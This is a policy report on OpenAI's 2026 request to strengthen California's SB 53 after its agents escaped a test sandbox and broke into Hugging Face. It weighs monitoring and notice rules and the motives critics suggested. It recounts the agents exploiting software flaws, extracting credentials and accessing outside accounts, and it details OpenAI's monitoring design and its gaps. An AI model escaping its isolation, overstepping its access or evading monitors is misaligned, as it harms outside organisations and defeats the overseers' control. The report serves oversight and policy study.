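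A report under SB 53 would not have given Delangue what he wanted. If the law had applied and OpenAI had discovered the incident on July 19, its report would have been due on August 3, the day he made his call. OpenAI would have sent it to Cal OES in confidence, and SB 53 does not require the company or the state to tell the victim. Even if legislators had kept the broader wording of July 2025, OpenAI could have met its reporting duty without telling Hugging Face whose models had attacked it.

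## What did OpenAI ask California to change in August 2026?

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that California should amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards". It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development. In September, Lehane wrote that OpenAI had advocated a third rule in California, which would require developers to notify any organization whose systems their models had broken into.

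### The LinkedIn post

Chase DiFeliciantonio reported on the post for Politico. The Next Web, which summarized his article, called OpenAI the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law. Later coverage is sometimes unclear about the post's date. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* came out on August 22, and a South Korean report, 김's *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?* (2026), dates the statement to August 23.

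OpenAI called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety." It presented state laws as groundwork for a national standard, a plan it calls reverse federalism. According to 김, the company promised to work with the legislature and the governor. It also said it wanted developers to catch problems early, respond quickly and share ways to make the industry safer.

The Next Web described the first proposal as extending the law to models still in training or evaluation. SB 53 already partly covers those models through its rules on internal use and incident reporting. The law's exception for evaluations covers only deception in tests designed to provoke it, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running in July.

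The bigger change in OpenAI's proposal would have been for the state to require a specific safety measure, monitoring. SB 53 mostly holds large developers to measures they choose themselves.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they keep people from stealing or altering the weights of unreleased models. In its cybersecurity proposal, OpenAI asked for protections against the models themselves, "specifically to prevent frontier models from circumventing internal security controls".

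OpenAI left most of the details open. *Pacing our model development*, an issue of its policy newsletter, describes the two proposals as "among other provisions", which suggests a longer list. But the accounts in Engadget, Fortune and The Next Web include no draft language, deadlines or penalties. Legislators were in the last days of their session and would have had little time to work these out. They also did not yet have OpenAI's full report on the Hugging Face incident, which came out five days after the request.

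### The training pause and Astra

Three days before the LinkedIn post, OpenAI had announced similar rules for itself in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It gave two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and early test results from an upcoming model called Astra. On August 7, OpenAI had determined that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the level above the "high" rating it gave GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Quiroz-Gutierrez described the critical level as the point where a model could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously.

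In August, OpenAI wrote only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. The company unveiled the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 4. That day, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Scott Wiener's office, described it without qualification as OpenAI's first model to reach the critical level.

OpenAI had slowed some of its work by then. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let projects resume one at a time under new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at a task.) On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra projects that did not yet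 meet the new security standards.

Smaller training runs and tests continued throughout the pause, and customers could still use OpenAI's products. The headline of Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) is therefore too broad, though the article says the company paused only some aspects of training.

State officials outside California were also putting pressure on the company. On August 3, the attorneys general of 15 states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Sam Altman about the break-in, accusing OpenAI of having "unleashed" an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight" (State Attorneys General, 2026).

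OpenAI's new internal rules show what it meant by monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

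OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

OpenAI had already started monitoring its models during training when it asked California to require the practice. The Next Web wrote that the company had not said whether it would do this if the amendments failed, but OpenAI had answered that question in its August 18 announcement, at least for its most capable models. The amendments would have required other developers to do the same and prevented OpenAI from stopping later.

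### What counted as a serious incident

In the LinkedIn post, OpenAI defined a potential serious incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and also "compromise the third party's confidential information". The Hugging Face break-in easily fits this definition. In one respect the definition is much broader than SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, because it doesn't require injury or a minimum amount of damage. Because of the word "could", a developer would also have to look for dangerous attempts as well as successful attacks.

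But the definition covers only one kind of misconduct. It would not cover a model that knocked a hospital's network offline by flooding it with traffic, because the model would not have got past any security controls or touched confidential information. It might not cover a model that obtained data by asking for it either. During the July incident, one of OpenAI's agents suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to request access, and another agent rejected the idea. If the first agent had sent the email and the owner had agreed, it would have been hard to say the agent had bypassed anything.

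The definition also leaves out attacks on the developer itself, such as the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own research computers, and models that copy their own weights or deceive the staff who oversee them. OpenAI's cybersecurity proposal would have helped with some of these cases by making internal systems harder to break into, but the monitoring rule would not have required a company to watch for them. The rule also would not have required monitoring for help with biological weapons, one of the main dangers in SB 53.

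Finally, the proposal applied only to models "under training or evaluation". Many AI companies let employees use unreleased models for everyday work such as writing code, and a model could attack an outside company during that work. OpenAI had recognized this risk in its own rules for Astra, which were broader than the law it asked for.

Legislators would have had a harder time deciding how good the monitoring had to be. If the law required only that developers monitor their models, a company could search its logs for a few suspicious words and claim to have complied. OpenAI's internal rules offered a starting point, since they specify which models and activities to cover and how quickly staff should respond. No coverage of the LinkedIn post suggests that OpenAI asked California to adopt those details.

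### The written-notice proposal

The earliest known public wording of the notice rule is in Lehane's post of September 9. Lehane wrote that developers should have to give "prompt written notice to affected parties" if a model still in development or evaluation breaks through the security controls of an outside organization. The duty would apply only if the model had no permission to do so and went on to "materially access, alter, or destroy" confidential information or protected systems there.

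Lehane introduced the idea of notice with the words "As we advocated in California", but he did not say when or to whom OpenAI had advocated it. Engadget, Fortune and The Next Web do not mention notice in their reports on the LinkedIn post. It may have been one of the "other provisions" in the newsletter, or OpenAI may have raised it privately with legislators. There is no good public evidence that it was part of the August 21 request, so it is safer to date it to September.

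The September wording covers damage to an organization's systems even if no confidential information is involved, which fixes a weakness in the August definition. It is narrower in another way, because a developer would have to monitor for conduct that *could* lead to a break-in but give notice only after a model had got in and done something "material". The developer would presumably be the first to judge whether that had happened, as it is under SB 53 when deciding whether an incident is reportable. Lehane also did not define "prompt", whereas SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report to the state.

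The idea resembles data breach laws. KQED pointed out that California requires hacked companies to disclose a breach, but no similar rule requires AI developers to disclose publicly that a model has escaped. OpenAI's proposal would require the company responsible for the attacker to inform the victim. Hugging Face would have had a legal right to the notice that OpenAI gave it voluntarily in July.

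The notice would go only to the affected parties. On reporting to the government, Lehane wrote that OpenAI supported federal requirements for "other serious AI incidents" and was still working out which incidents they should cover.

### How the rules would have applied in July

Suppose that California had adopted all three rules before the summer of 2026, in the words OpenAI used publicly.

Before the incident, OpenAI would have had to monitor both the training runs in which its agents first misbehaved and the ExploitGym test. It was already monitoring many of its large training runs, but not that test. It would also have had to strengthen the isolation of its test environment. How much difference this would have made depends on the standard in the law. OpenAI had isolation measures, and the agents got around them partly by exploiting unknown software flaws, so the company could have argued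 that its security had been reasonable.

That argument would have been weaker after the early July outage, because by then OpenAI knew that the service its agents had been abusing had security problems. A rule against models "circumventing internal security controls" might have made the company investigate more thoroughly before restarting the tests.

Monitoring would probably have mattered most in the next few days. The agents began extracting credentials from Hugging Face's servers on July 11. If OpenAI is right that its current monitoring system would have raised an alert more than a day earlier, staff following the company's new rule about pausing suspicious activity might have prevented the attack. But OpenAI had an advantage when it tested the system on old records, because it knew what to look for. It also used hindsight during its investigation to make its monitors better at detecting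 this kind of behavior, and it does not say how much that work improved the current system.

The public wording of OpenAI's proposal would have required the company to monitor its models, but not to stop a test or inform senior staff when the monitoring found warning signs. One OpenAI team had seen warning signs in May, but they had not led to an effective response.

If the attack had happened anyway, the notice rule would have applied once OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI told Hugging Face within about two days of discovering the suspicious activity, which would almost certainly count as prompt, so the rule alone would have changed little for Hugging Face. A notice rule works much better alongside good monitoring, because a company can't give notice of an attack it doesn't know about.

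OpenAI would also have had to decide who else was an affected party. Taking control of a Modal customer's application looks like material access, so the customer, and perhaps Modal, should have received a notice.

The four accounts on other services are a less clear case. According to OpenAI, its models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. A lawyer could argue that using a publicly exposed password does not circumvent a security control, or that looking around an account is not "material". OpenAI said it would keep notifying the owners of the services directly, but another company might have relied on those arguments and said nothing.

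The notice rule did not include the state, so California would not necessarily have heard about any of this. A broader definition of a critical safety incident does not appear in any public description of OpenAI's August request. The harm requirements would have stayed in place, so OpenAI probably still would not have had to report the break-in to Cal OES. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident. That contact was separate from SB 53's reporting system.

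The public would have had no right to the information either. Hugging Face could have published the notice it received, and probably would have, since it had already disclosed the attack. But another victim, worried about its reputation, might have kept quiet. If the developer did too, the public and California's safety officials might never have found out that an AI model had broken into a company.

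### The 2025 letter, SB 53 and the 2026 request

The table compares what Lehane asked for in August 2025, what SB 53 requires, and what OpenAI asked for a year later. The last column includes the notice rule, although its public wording dates from September.

| | OpenAI's letter, August 2025 | SB 53 as enacted | OpenAI's request, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | European or federal bodies, whose frameworks would count as compliance with state rules | California sets the duties, and large developers write their own safety frameworks | California adds specific safety measures, as a step toward a national standard |
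| Duties before release | Whatever the European code or federal agreement contains | Large developers publish and follow a framework, and send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Monitor models in training and evaluation, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development |
| Reporting | No separate state duty for companies in another framework | Critical safety incidents go to Cal OES in confidence | Written notice to affected parties, with no known change to state reports |
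| Outside checks | Federal testing under voluntary agreements | None required, but large developers must describe any use of outside assessors | None mentioned |
| Penalties | None proposed | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | No change mentioned |

OpenAI's position changed most on who should set the rules. In 2025, it asked California to defer to other frameworks. A year later, it wanted the state to go beyond its existing law without waiting for Congress.

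OpenAI was more consistent about outside checks. By August 2026, it had supported annual audits in Illinois, but there is no sign that it asked California to restore the audits that legislators had cut from SB 53. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposed making CAISI the federal government's main institution for frontier AI safety. In September, Lehane still preferred federal technical assessments but also endorsed separate California bills on independent assessors and auditors.

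This left a gap in the monitoring proposal, because the company would control the records showing whether its models had tried to break into someone else's systems. Without an auditor, California would mostly depend on the company's own account or on an employee willing to report a problem. Lehane had argued in 2025 that states were poorly placed to conduct technical reviews, and judging whether an AI company monitors its models well enough is fairly technical.

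The penalties would have depended on how legislators wrote the amendment. SB 53 lists the failures for which the attorney general can seek a fine, and failing to monitor a model is not one of them. Legislators could have added it, or they could have required every large developer to include monitoring in its safety framework, in which case the existing fine for breaking a framework would have applied.

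## How did the press, lawmakers and critics explain the change?

Most outlets that covered OpenAI's request treated it as a change of mind. OpenAI said recent incidents had shown the need for stronger protections. Darren Kimura, a software executive, thought stricter rules could hold back the company's competitors. Pranav Dixit, a journalist, thought OpenAI was getting good publicity from its own dangerous models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, accused AI companies of complaining about a race while fighting the rules that might restrain it.

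### Reports of a reversal

Engadget called the request "a surprising 180". Begeek's *OpenAI fait volte-face sur la sécurité de l’IA en Californie* (2026) used the French term for an about-face and described SB 53 as a law OpenAI had fought. In China, 凤凰网's *OpenAI一改此前立场，呼吁加州强化AI安全法案* (2026) said in its headline that the company had changed its earlier stance. A South Korean outlet asked in its headline why a company that used to oppose state-by-state AI regulation had changed its position. TechCrunch's *OpenAI says California should strengthen its AI safety bill* (2026) was more restrained, describing SB 53 as a bill OpenAI "previously opposed".

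These reports are not all independent. *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) is a Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch story, and the Chinese article follows nearly the same text. Both describe OpenAI's support as remarkable because of its earlier opposition. As evidence of that opposition, Сизов linked to a September 2025 TechCrunch article about Anthropic's endorsement of the bill. Some of the international coverage therefore probably took the word "opposed" from a single American story.

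Engadget also wrote that OpenAI had opposed "the bill" in 2024, before SB 53 existed. OpenAI openly opposed a different bill that year, SB 1047. In 2025, it tried to weaken SB 53 without formally opposing it. Treating the two bills as one makes OpenAI's change of position look greater than it was.

The South Korean headline was more accurate, because OpenAI had supported a moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025. But the request was less surprising to people who had followed the company's politics that spring. The Next Web described SB 53 as a law OpenAI "once fought" and added that the company had since backed stronger laws in New York and Illinois.

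Some later coverage left out the reversal. When OpenAI endorsed four more California bills in September, the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* opened with the company's support for the bills and its appeal to Congress. Yet this time OpenAI had admitted changing its mind, with Lehane writing that it had not endorsed some of the four bills in the past and was supporting them after "reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities".

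The Hugging Face incident is the obvious cause if OpenAI changed its position in August, but it can explain only the later part of the change if the shift began in May, when OpenAI endorsed annual audits in Illinois.

### Learning from the incident

In the LinkedIn post, OpenAI wrote that recent incidents highlighted the need for these protections and for updating them as new risks appeared, according to 凤凰网. Lehane told the Guardian that AI had reached "a different moment" in what it could do, The Next Web reported.

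Altman described the training slowdown as keeping a promise. He wrote on X that "we always said we would take action" if models' capabilities outpaced safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI likewise presented itself as a supporter of SB 53 that now wanted a stronger law, and did not admit to having changed its mind.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed during the fight over the bill, recalled how the company had behaved at the time and found its claim of support "a little funny". OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it.

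Even so, Calvin called the post a good clarification and welcomed the specific request. He wrote that policymakers are still new to the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release, so it helps to have OpenAI say so. A skeptical legislator can dismiss an advocacy group's warning about unreleased models as speculation, but it is much harder to dismiss one from a developer whose own unreleased model has just attacked another company.

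SB 53 already required large developers to send the state summaries of risk from internal use of their models, so the idea was not completely new in Sacramento. Legislators had accepted that an unreleased model could be dangerous but had required little action to address the danger.

The content of OpenAI's request is good evidence that the company learned something from the Hugging Face incident. The request's definition of a serious incident nearly describes what happened to Hugging Face. OpenAI also tightened its own practices before asking for a law.

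But OpenAI seems to have learned only part of the lesson. It had missed warning signs in May and had not run its monitoring system on the test that led to the attack. Those failures are a reason both to improve monitoring and to let outsiders check whether a company monitors its models properly. OpenAI asked California only for better monitoring, and in the same week it wrote to Massachusetts legislators to object to frequent outside evaluations of its models.

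OpenAI answered that the federal government could set consistent standards for outside assessors. It might also have thought that a short list of changes had a better chance of passing in the last days of California's session. Neither point explains why it did not ask the state to drop the injury requirement from the loss-of-control clause. That change of a few words would probably have made the Hugging Face incident reportable.

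### Costs for competitors

Kimura is the chief executive of AI Squared, which specializes in systems for controlling AI. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez, who covered the request for Fortune, that stricter rules would push costs onto "independent model developers, smaller upstarts". He said they would need more staff and technology, along with internal policies and committees to review them, which would slow these companies down. Kimura thought the expense could become a regulatory "moat" protecting established companies such as OpenAI.

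His company might win customers if California made monitoring compulsory, so he was not obviously arguing in his own interest. But a seller of control systems also benefits when people believe that good controls are hard to build.

OpenAI's statements support Kimura on the size of the costs. The company said its new security standards had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In 2025, it had warned about compliance costs for small companies.

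Those costs matter less to small companies if the rules don't apply to them, and SB 53's main duties fall only on large frontier developers. Brookings, a think tank, estimated that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Transformer had concluded in 2025 that the higher revenue threshold exempted all but the largest developers. News reports of OpenAI's post do not mention any request to lower the law's revenue or computing threshold.

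Kimura's argument could still apply to a young company that trains a very large model before it earns much money. SB 53 imposes a few duties on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. OpenAI asked for monitoring of "frontier models", but it is unclear from its published wording whether smaller frontier developers would have to do this monitoring.

The burden on such a company would depend on the kind of cost. The extra computing for monitoring, which OpenAI put at about 20%, grows with the activity being monitored, so it takes the same share of a small company's computing budget as of a large one's. But a company has to design the system and pay people to answer its alerts even if it trains only one model.

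Suppose a large developer spends $1 billion a year on computing that it has to monitor, and a smaller one spends $50 million. If monitoring costs 20% of that spending, they pay $200 million and $10 million. If each also needs $20 million a year for engineers and for staff who can respond to an alert at any hour, that adds 2% to the large developer's computing bill and 40% to the smaller one's. All of these figures except the 20% are invented. Any advantage for large developers over smaller ones would come mostly from the staffing costs, and legislators could prevent much of it by limiting the monitoring rule to large frontier developers.

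The thresholds may also exempt fewer companies over time. The computing threshold is a fixed number, so more developers will cross it as computing gets cheaper, unless legislators raise it. Quiroz-Gutierrez, explaining Kimura's argument, similarly wrote that the requirements might "eventually apply to more companies".

In September, Lehane in effect replied. He wrote that Congress should apply safety requirements to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to startups, and that the requirements should avoid "entrenching incumbents". California's SB 53 already works roughly this way.

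However, a law that covers only a few laboratories still covers OpenAI's closest competitors. A more plausible commercial motive is that OpenAI wanted those companies to take on burdens it had already accepted. It had spent money and lost time on new safeguards in August, and any competitor that did not do the same could use the delay to catch up. OpenAI came close to saying this when it told Fortune's readers that it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry".

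This motive would not make the proposal bad. Safety laws often work by stopping careless companies from undercutting careful ones. Kimura accepted that the rules might be necessary even if OpenAI gained from them.

Lehane told the Guardian that attacks would come from open-source models, many of them Chinese, that were only months behind the best closed ones. In 2025, he had argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws. If he was right, stricter rules in California would have put OpenAI at a disadvantage against the Chinese competitors he described as most threatening, which makes protection from competition a less plausible reason for OpenAI's request.

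### Publicity and the stock market listing

Dixit of Business Insider gave the most cynical explanation. As The Next Web summarized it, OpenAI gets to say that its unreleased models are frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Dixit was apparently discussing the training slowdown, but the argument also applies to OpenAI's request for a law to restrain its models, because the request also advertised how powerful they were.

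Lehane's remarks to the Guardian fit this reading. He said people should prepare for "ongoing, persistent" attacks by AI systems and would need "really superior models to fend them off". OpenAI sells such models. He admitted that this message was "not necessarily going to make the public feel great".

The slowdown also gave OpenAI a chance to look more careful than Anthropic, which had long been known as the more cautious company. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios called the contrast "a bit of a script flip".

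OpenAI had reason to improve its reputation. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) drew on a TIME interview in which Altman discussed the company's troubles ahead of its planned stock market listing. "We clearly had some missteps as a company," he said, and acknowledged that people were "pretty negative on AI". Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the request could help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it advocated safe development.

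The listing is weaker evidence for this explanation than it first appears. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, recalled that the New York Times had reported in June, before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was leaning toward moving its listing from 2026 to 2027. If so, OpenAI had no urgent need in August to impress potential investors in a fall listing. It might still have wanted to repair its reputation before a 2027 listing that could value it at $1 trillion.

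On September 11, Altman confirmed that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment". Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) reported in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that he was happy to do the safety work "as a private company". They thought his decision put pressure on Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which investors also expected to go public that year.

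Altman's reason is believable. He said OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that did not obviously serve its business, and a company without public shareholders can more easily accept a costly delay. But in June, a top consideration had been SpaceX's stock market debut, after which the shares rose and then quickly fell. By September, Altman was presenting the delay in going public as a safety decision. Both reasons may have been real, but this is still the kind of behavior Dixit had in mind, in which OpenAI takes credit for caution when it may have had other reasons to slow down.

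A Google DeepMind employee who spoke to Dixit disagreed with the cynical reading and described the break-ins as a wake-up call for companies to better secure the environments in which they train models. A competitor's employee has little reason to flatter OpenAI, but DeepMind would also benefit if the public saw such incidents as a shared technical problem rather than one company's negligence.

Much of the publicity was unflattering. Albergotti (2026) wrote in Semafor's *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that OpenAI had "allowed its AI models to secretly conspire with one another" and escape. TIME's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also connected the slowdown to the escape. When OpenAI asked for a stronger law three days later, most reporters retold the story of the hack.

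Publicity explains the LinkedIn post better than it explains OpenAI's internal measures. The post required almost no resources, and Politico thought it was unclear whether the changes could pass before the legislative session ended. The pause and the monitoring used research time and computing power, more than a company would need to use just to get good headlines.

### Brundage and the AI race

Brundage, who now leads an institute for AI verification, argued in the Guardian that a company has no right to complain about "an irresponsible AI race" if it fights sensible safeguards. He pointed out that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws.

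His argument depends on the reason AI companies give for racing, which is that any company that slowed down would be overtaken by the others. If that is true, a binding rule is one of the few ways a company could slow down without falling behind, because it slows all of them at once. A company that believes this should therefore want such rules, and fighting them gives people a reason to doubt its explanation.

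The DeepMind employee described the same problem. When Dixit asked whether OpenAI's pause had made government intervention less necessary, the employee said no, because companies that are behind have too much to lose by slowing down. The employee doubted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would ever slow down by choice.

This employee was one of 1,134 AI insiders who had asked Washington in July for a way to slow the race. The statement that Fortune (2026) covered on July 29 was apparently theirs. Its signers wanted the government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said many of the signers he had talked to did not want a pause but wanted the option later, with support from a third party.

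Brundage's charge fits OpenAI's record in 2025 quite well, since the company supported the moratorium on state AI regulation and its president helped fund Leading the Future. Without a federal law, blocking the states would have left few rules of any kind, which weakens any reply OpenAI could make that it objected to conflicting rules and not to safeguards as such.

By August 2026, the charge was only partly true. OpenAI was asking California to go beyond SB 53, roughly as its critics had wanted, but it was also resisting the stricter evaluations in Massachusetts.

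OpenAI's research did not slow down across the board either. On September 6, it announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). It raised serious safety questions along with that announcement. Two days later, it announced that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A company that believes it is in a race can, without contradiction, want a rule that slows everybody and keep going until there is one.

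Brundage was judging whether the companies were sincere, not explaining why OpenAI changed its position. His argument is still a reason to welcome the change without fully trusting it. If a company was wrong to fight safeguards in 2025, critics can hardly object when it asks for them in 2026, but they can check whether it supports the next bill that would burden it.

### Lawmakers and political pressure

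Politico sought comment on OpenAI's change of position from the two politicians most responsible for SB 53, Newsom and Scott Wiener, but neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's spokesperson responded. On September 4, Wiener's office published a call for an industry-wide safety pact from the lawmakers behind several state AI safety laws. A few days later, Pho reported that Wiener regretted the narrower law, but his complaint was about Newsom's veto of SB 1047, not OpenAI's motives.

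The Trump administration was less receptive to the companies' broader appeals for restraint. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." His answer helps explain why OpenAI took its request to a state, though he was not talking about SB 53, whose proposed amendments would not have required a pause. Lehane told the Guardian that he wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development, but he did not expect one until a new Congress arrived in early 2027.

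Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that failed to slow down, and TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI announced its slowdown just over a week later. The threat may have added to the pressure, but it can't have started the slowdown, because OpenAI had restricted its models right after the July attack and had paused some of its work on Astra by August 10. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the pause as possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of cybersecurity concerns.

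Political pressure is a good explanation for the longer-term change in OpenAI's position. By the spring, Lehane already expected heavily Democratic states to regulate AI whatever OpenAI did. After the attack, the letter from 15 state attorneys general added to the pressure. A company that expects new rules has a strong reason to propose some first, especially rules it already follows.

This explanation fits more of the record than the others. It accounts for the Illinois endorsement in May, two months before the attack, and helps explain why OpenAI asked for monitoring it already did while opposing evaluations that outsiders would control. The attack still made new rules more likely and gave OpenAI a specific problem to address.

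### Evidence that could settle the question

Any draft language that OpenAI gave to California legislators would be the most useful evidence. A draft that imposed monitoring on every frontier developer, including those with little revenue, would support Kimura's argument. One that covered only large developers would suggest that OpenAI was more concerned with its closest competitors, or simply with safety.

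Records of what OpenAI did after August 21 would help test the publicity explanation. If the company wanted only favorable coverage, it would have had little reason to keep working on the details after the coverage ended. Companies that lobby in California must report which bills they lobbied on, and committee staff record formal letters of support and opposition.

OpenAI's reaction to a tougher version of its own proposal would be more revealing. A legislator could address failures that the Hugging Face incident exposed by adding outside access to the monitoring records, or by requiring companies to report break-ins to the state as well as to the victims. If OpenAI accepted these changes, it would be easier to believe that it had learned from the incident. Opposition would be harder to interpret, since OpenAI might have a sound objection to the wording. But repeated opposition to any outside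 check would suggest that it mainly wanted to choose its own rules.

Internal documents could show when OpenAI's staff first proposed a monitoring law. If they had proposed one before July, the attack was at most an opportunity to announce it. If the idea first came up in the investigation of the attack, the company's own explanation would look much stronger. A lawsuit or a government investigation might make such documents public.

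## What has California done since OpenAI's request?

California does not appear to have adopted any of the changes to SB 53 that OpenAI requested on August 21, 2026, ten days before the legislative session ended. In a September 9 policy post, Lehane was still arguing that developers should have to monitor their models and notify victims, which suggests that neither duty had become law. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that on September 18 Newsom told state agencies to recommend ways to expand the incidents companies must report to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He would have had little reason to request those recommendations if legislators had just expanded the reporting requirement themselves.

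Since OpenAI's request, Newsom has signed two laws on independent AI assessment, and his administration has recommended much stricter rules than OpenAI asked for. Attorney General Rob Bonta has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. On December 7, an assemblymember introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53.

### The last ten days of the session

OpenAI's request was unlikely to succeed because it came so late. The deadline for introducing new bills had passed in February, so a legislator would have had to add the company's proposals to a bill already under consideration. The state constitution also requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a vote, which left about a week to agree on the wording. It is unclear whether any legislator tried to add the proposals to a bill.

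On August 28, after that week had ended, OpenAI wrote to Newsom about a different bill. In the letter, OpenAI (2026) "strongly supports" SB 1119, on children's use of companion chatbots, and lists the provisions it likes, including age checks and independent audits. Such a letter is an ordinary way to lobby for a bill, whereas the best-known form of the company's request on SB 53 is a LinkedIn post.

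The failure to amend SB 53 is weak evidence about whether OpenAI was sincere, because SB 53 itself took almost nine months to pass, even with a determined author. But the timing also meant that OpenAI could ask for a stricter law with little risk of having to obey it soon. The company's response to bills that have a full year to pass is a better test of its sincerity.

### The endorsements of September 9

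In his September post, Lehane mainly called for a national law and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He wanted "mandatory, capability-based" safety rules, with duties that depend on what a company's models can do. The law would cover common tests, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. It would also set shared ways to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was not yet happening and that nobody should pursue it until they could do so safely.

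In March 2025, he had proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would spare AI companies from state laws. Now he wanted binding federal rules, and he encouraged states to keep legislating until Congress passed them. He did not endorse a particular federal bill, but wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar".

The bills he did endorse were four from California, all of which had already passed the legislature.

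| Bill | What it does | Who has new duties | What Newsom did |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks | The organizations that assess AI | Signed it on September 9 |
| AB 1405 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence | AI auditors | Signed it on September 9 |
| SB 1119 | Requires age checks, risk assessments and audits for companion chatbots that children use | Chatbot operators | Signed it on September 10 |
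| AB 1864 | Requires makers of synthetic genes, and of benchtop machines that produce them, to follow federal screening standards | Gene-synthesis companies and equipment makers | Unclear |

AB 1864 would make it harder for someone to order the genetic material for a biological weapon that an AI model helped design. Newsom announced another group of new AI laws on September 30 in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), but it is unclear whether AB 1864 was among them.

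Three of the four bills put their main duties on auditors, assessors or companies that make DNA. Only SB 1119 clearly adds to the work of a company like OpenAI. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, described it as the only law in the country that requires companion chatbot operators to assess the risks to children comprehensively and submit to independent child-safety audits. It also limits by default how long a child can chat. These requirements are a real burden, but they are unrelated to the problem of models escaping their tests.

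Lehane did not name the bills that OpenAI had not endorsed before, or make clear whether the company had opposed any of them or had taken no position. SB 1119 is probably not one of them, since OpenAI had backed it in writing twelve days earlier. SB 813 and AB 1405 are more likely. OpenAI had long preferred that the federal government handle technical assessments, and Lehane repeated that preference while endorsing SB 813. AB 1405 was already before the state senate in July 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), so OpenAI had had plenty of time to support it.

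OpenAI may well have reconsidered because of the jump in models' abilities, as he wrote, but the endorsements came too late to help any of the bills through the legislature. They probably also came too late to influence Newsom on SB 813 and AB 1405, which he signed the day the post came out.

### What the auditing laws do

The two auditing laws are meant to create an auditing profession that California can rely on. Under SB 813, the state can designate "independent verification organizations", outside groups qualified to assess AI systems for safety. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version proposed a new state commission on AI standards and safety, and the state senate passed the bill 31–7.

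AB 1405 regulates the auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Government Operations Agency must open the auditor registry by January 1, 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". Both laws define this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

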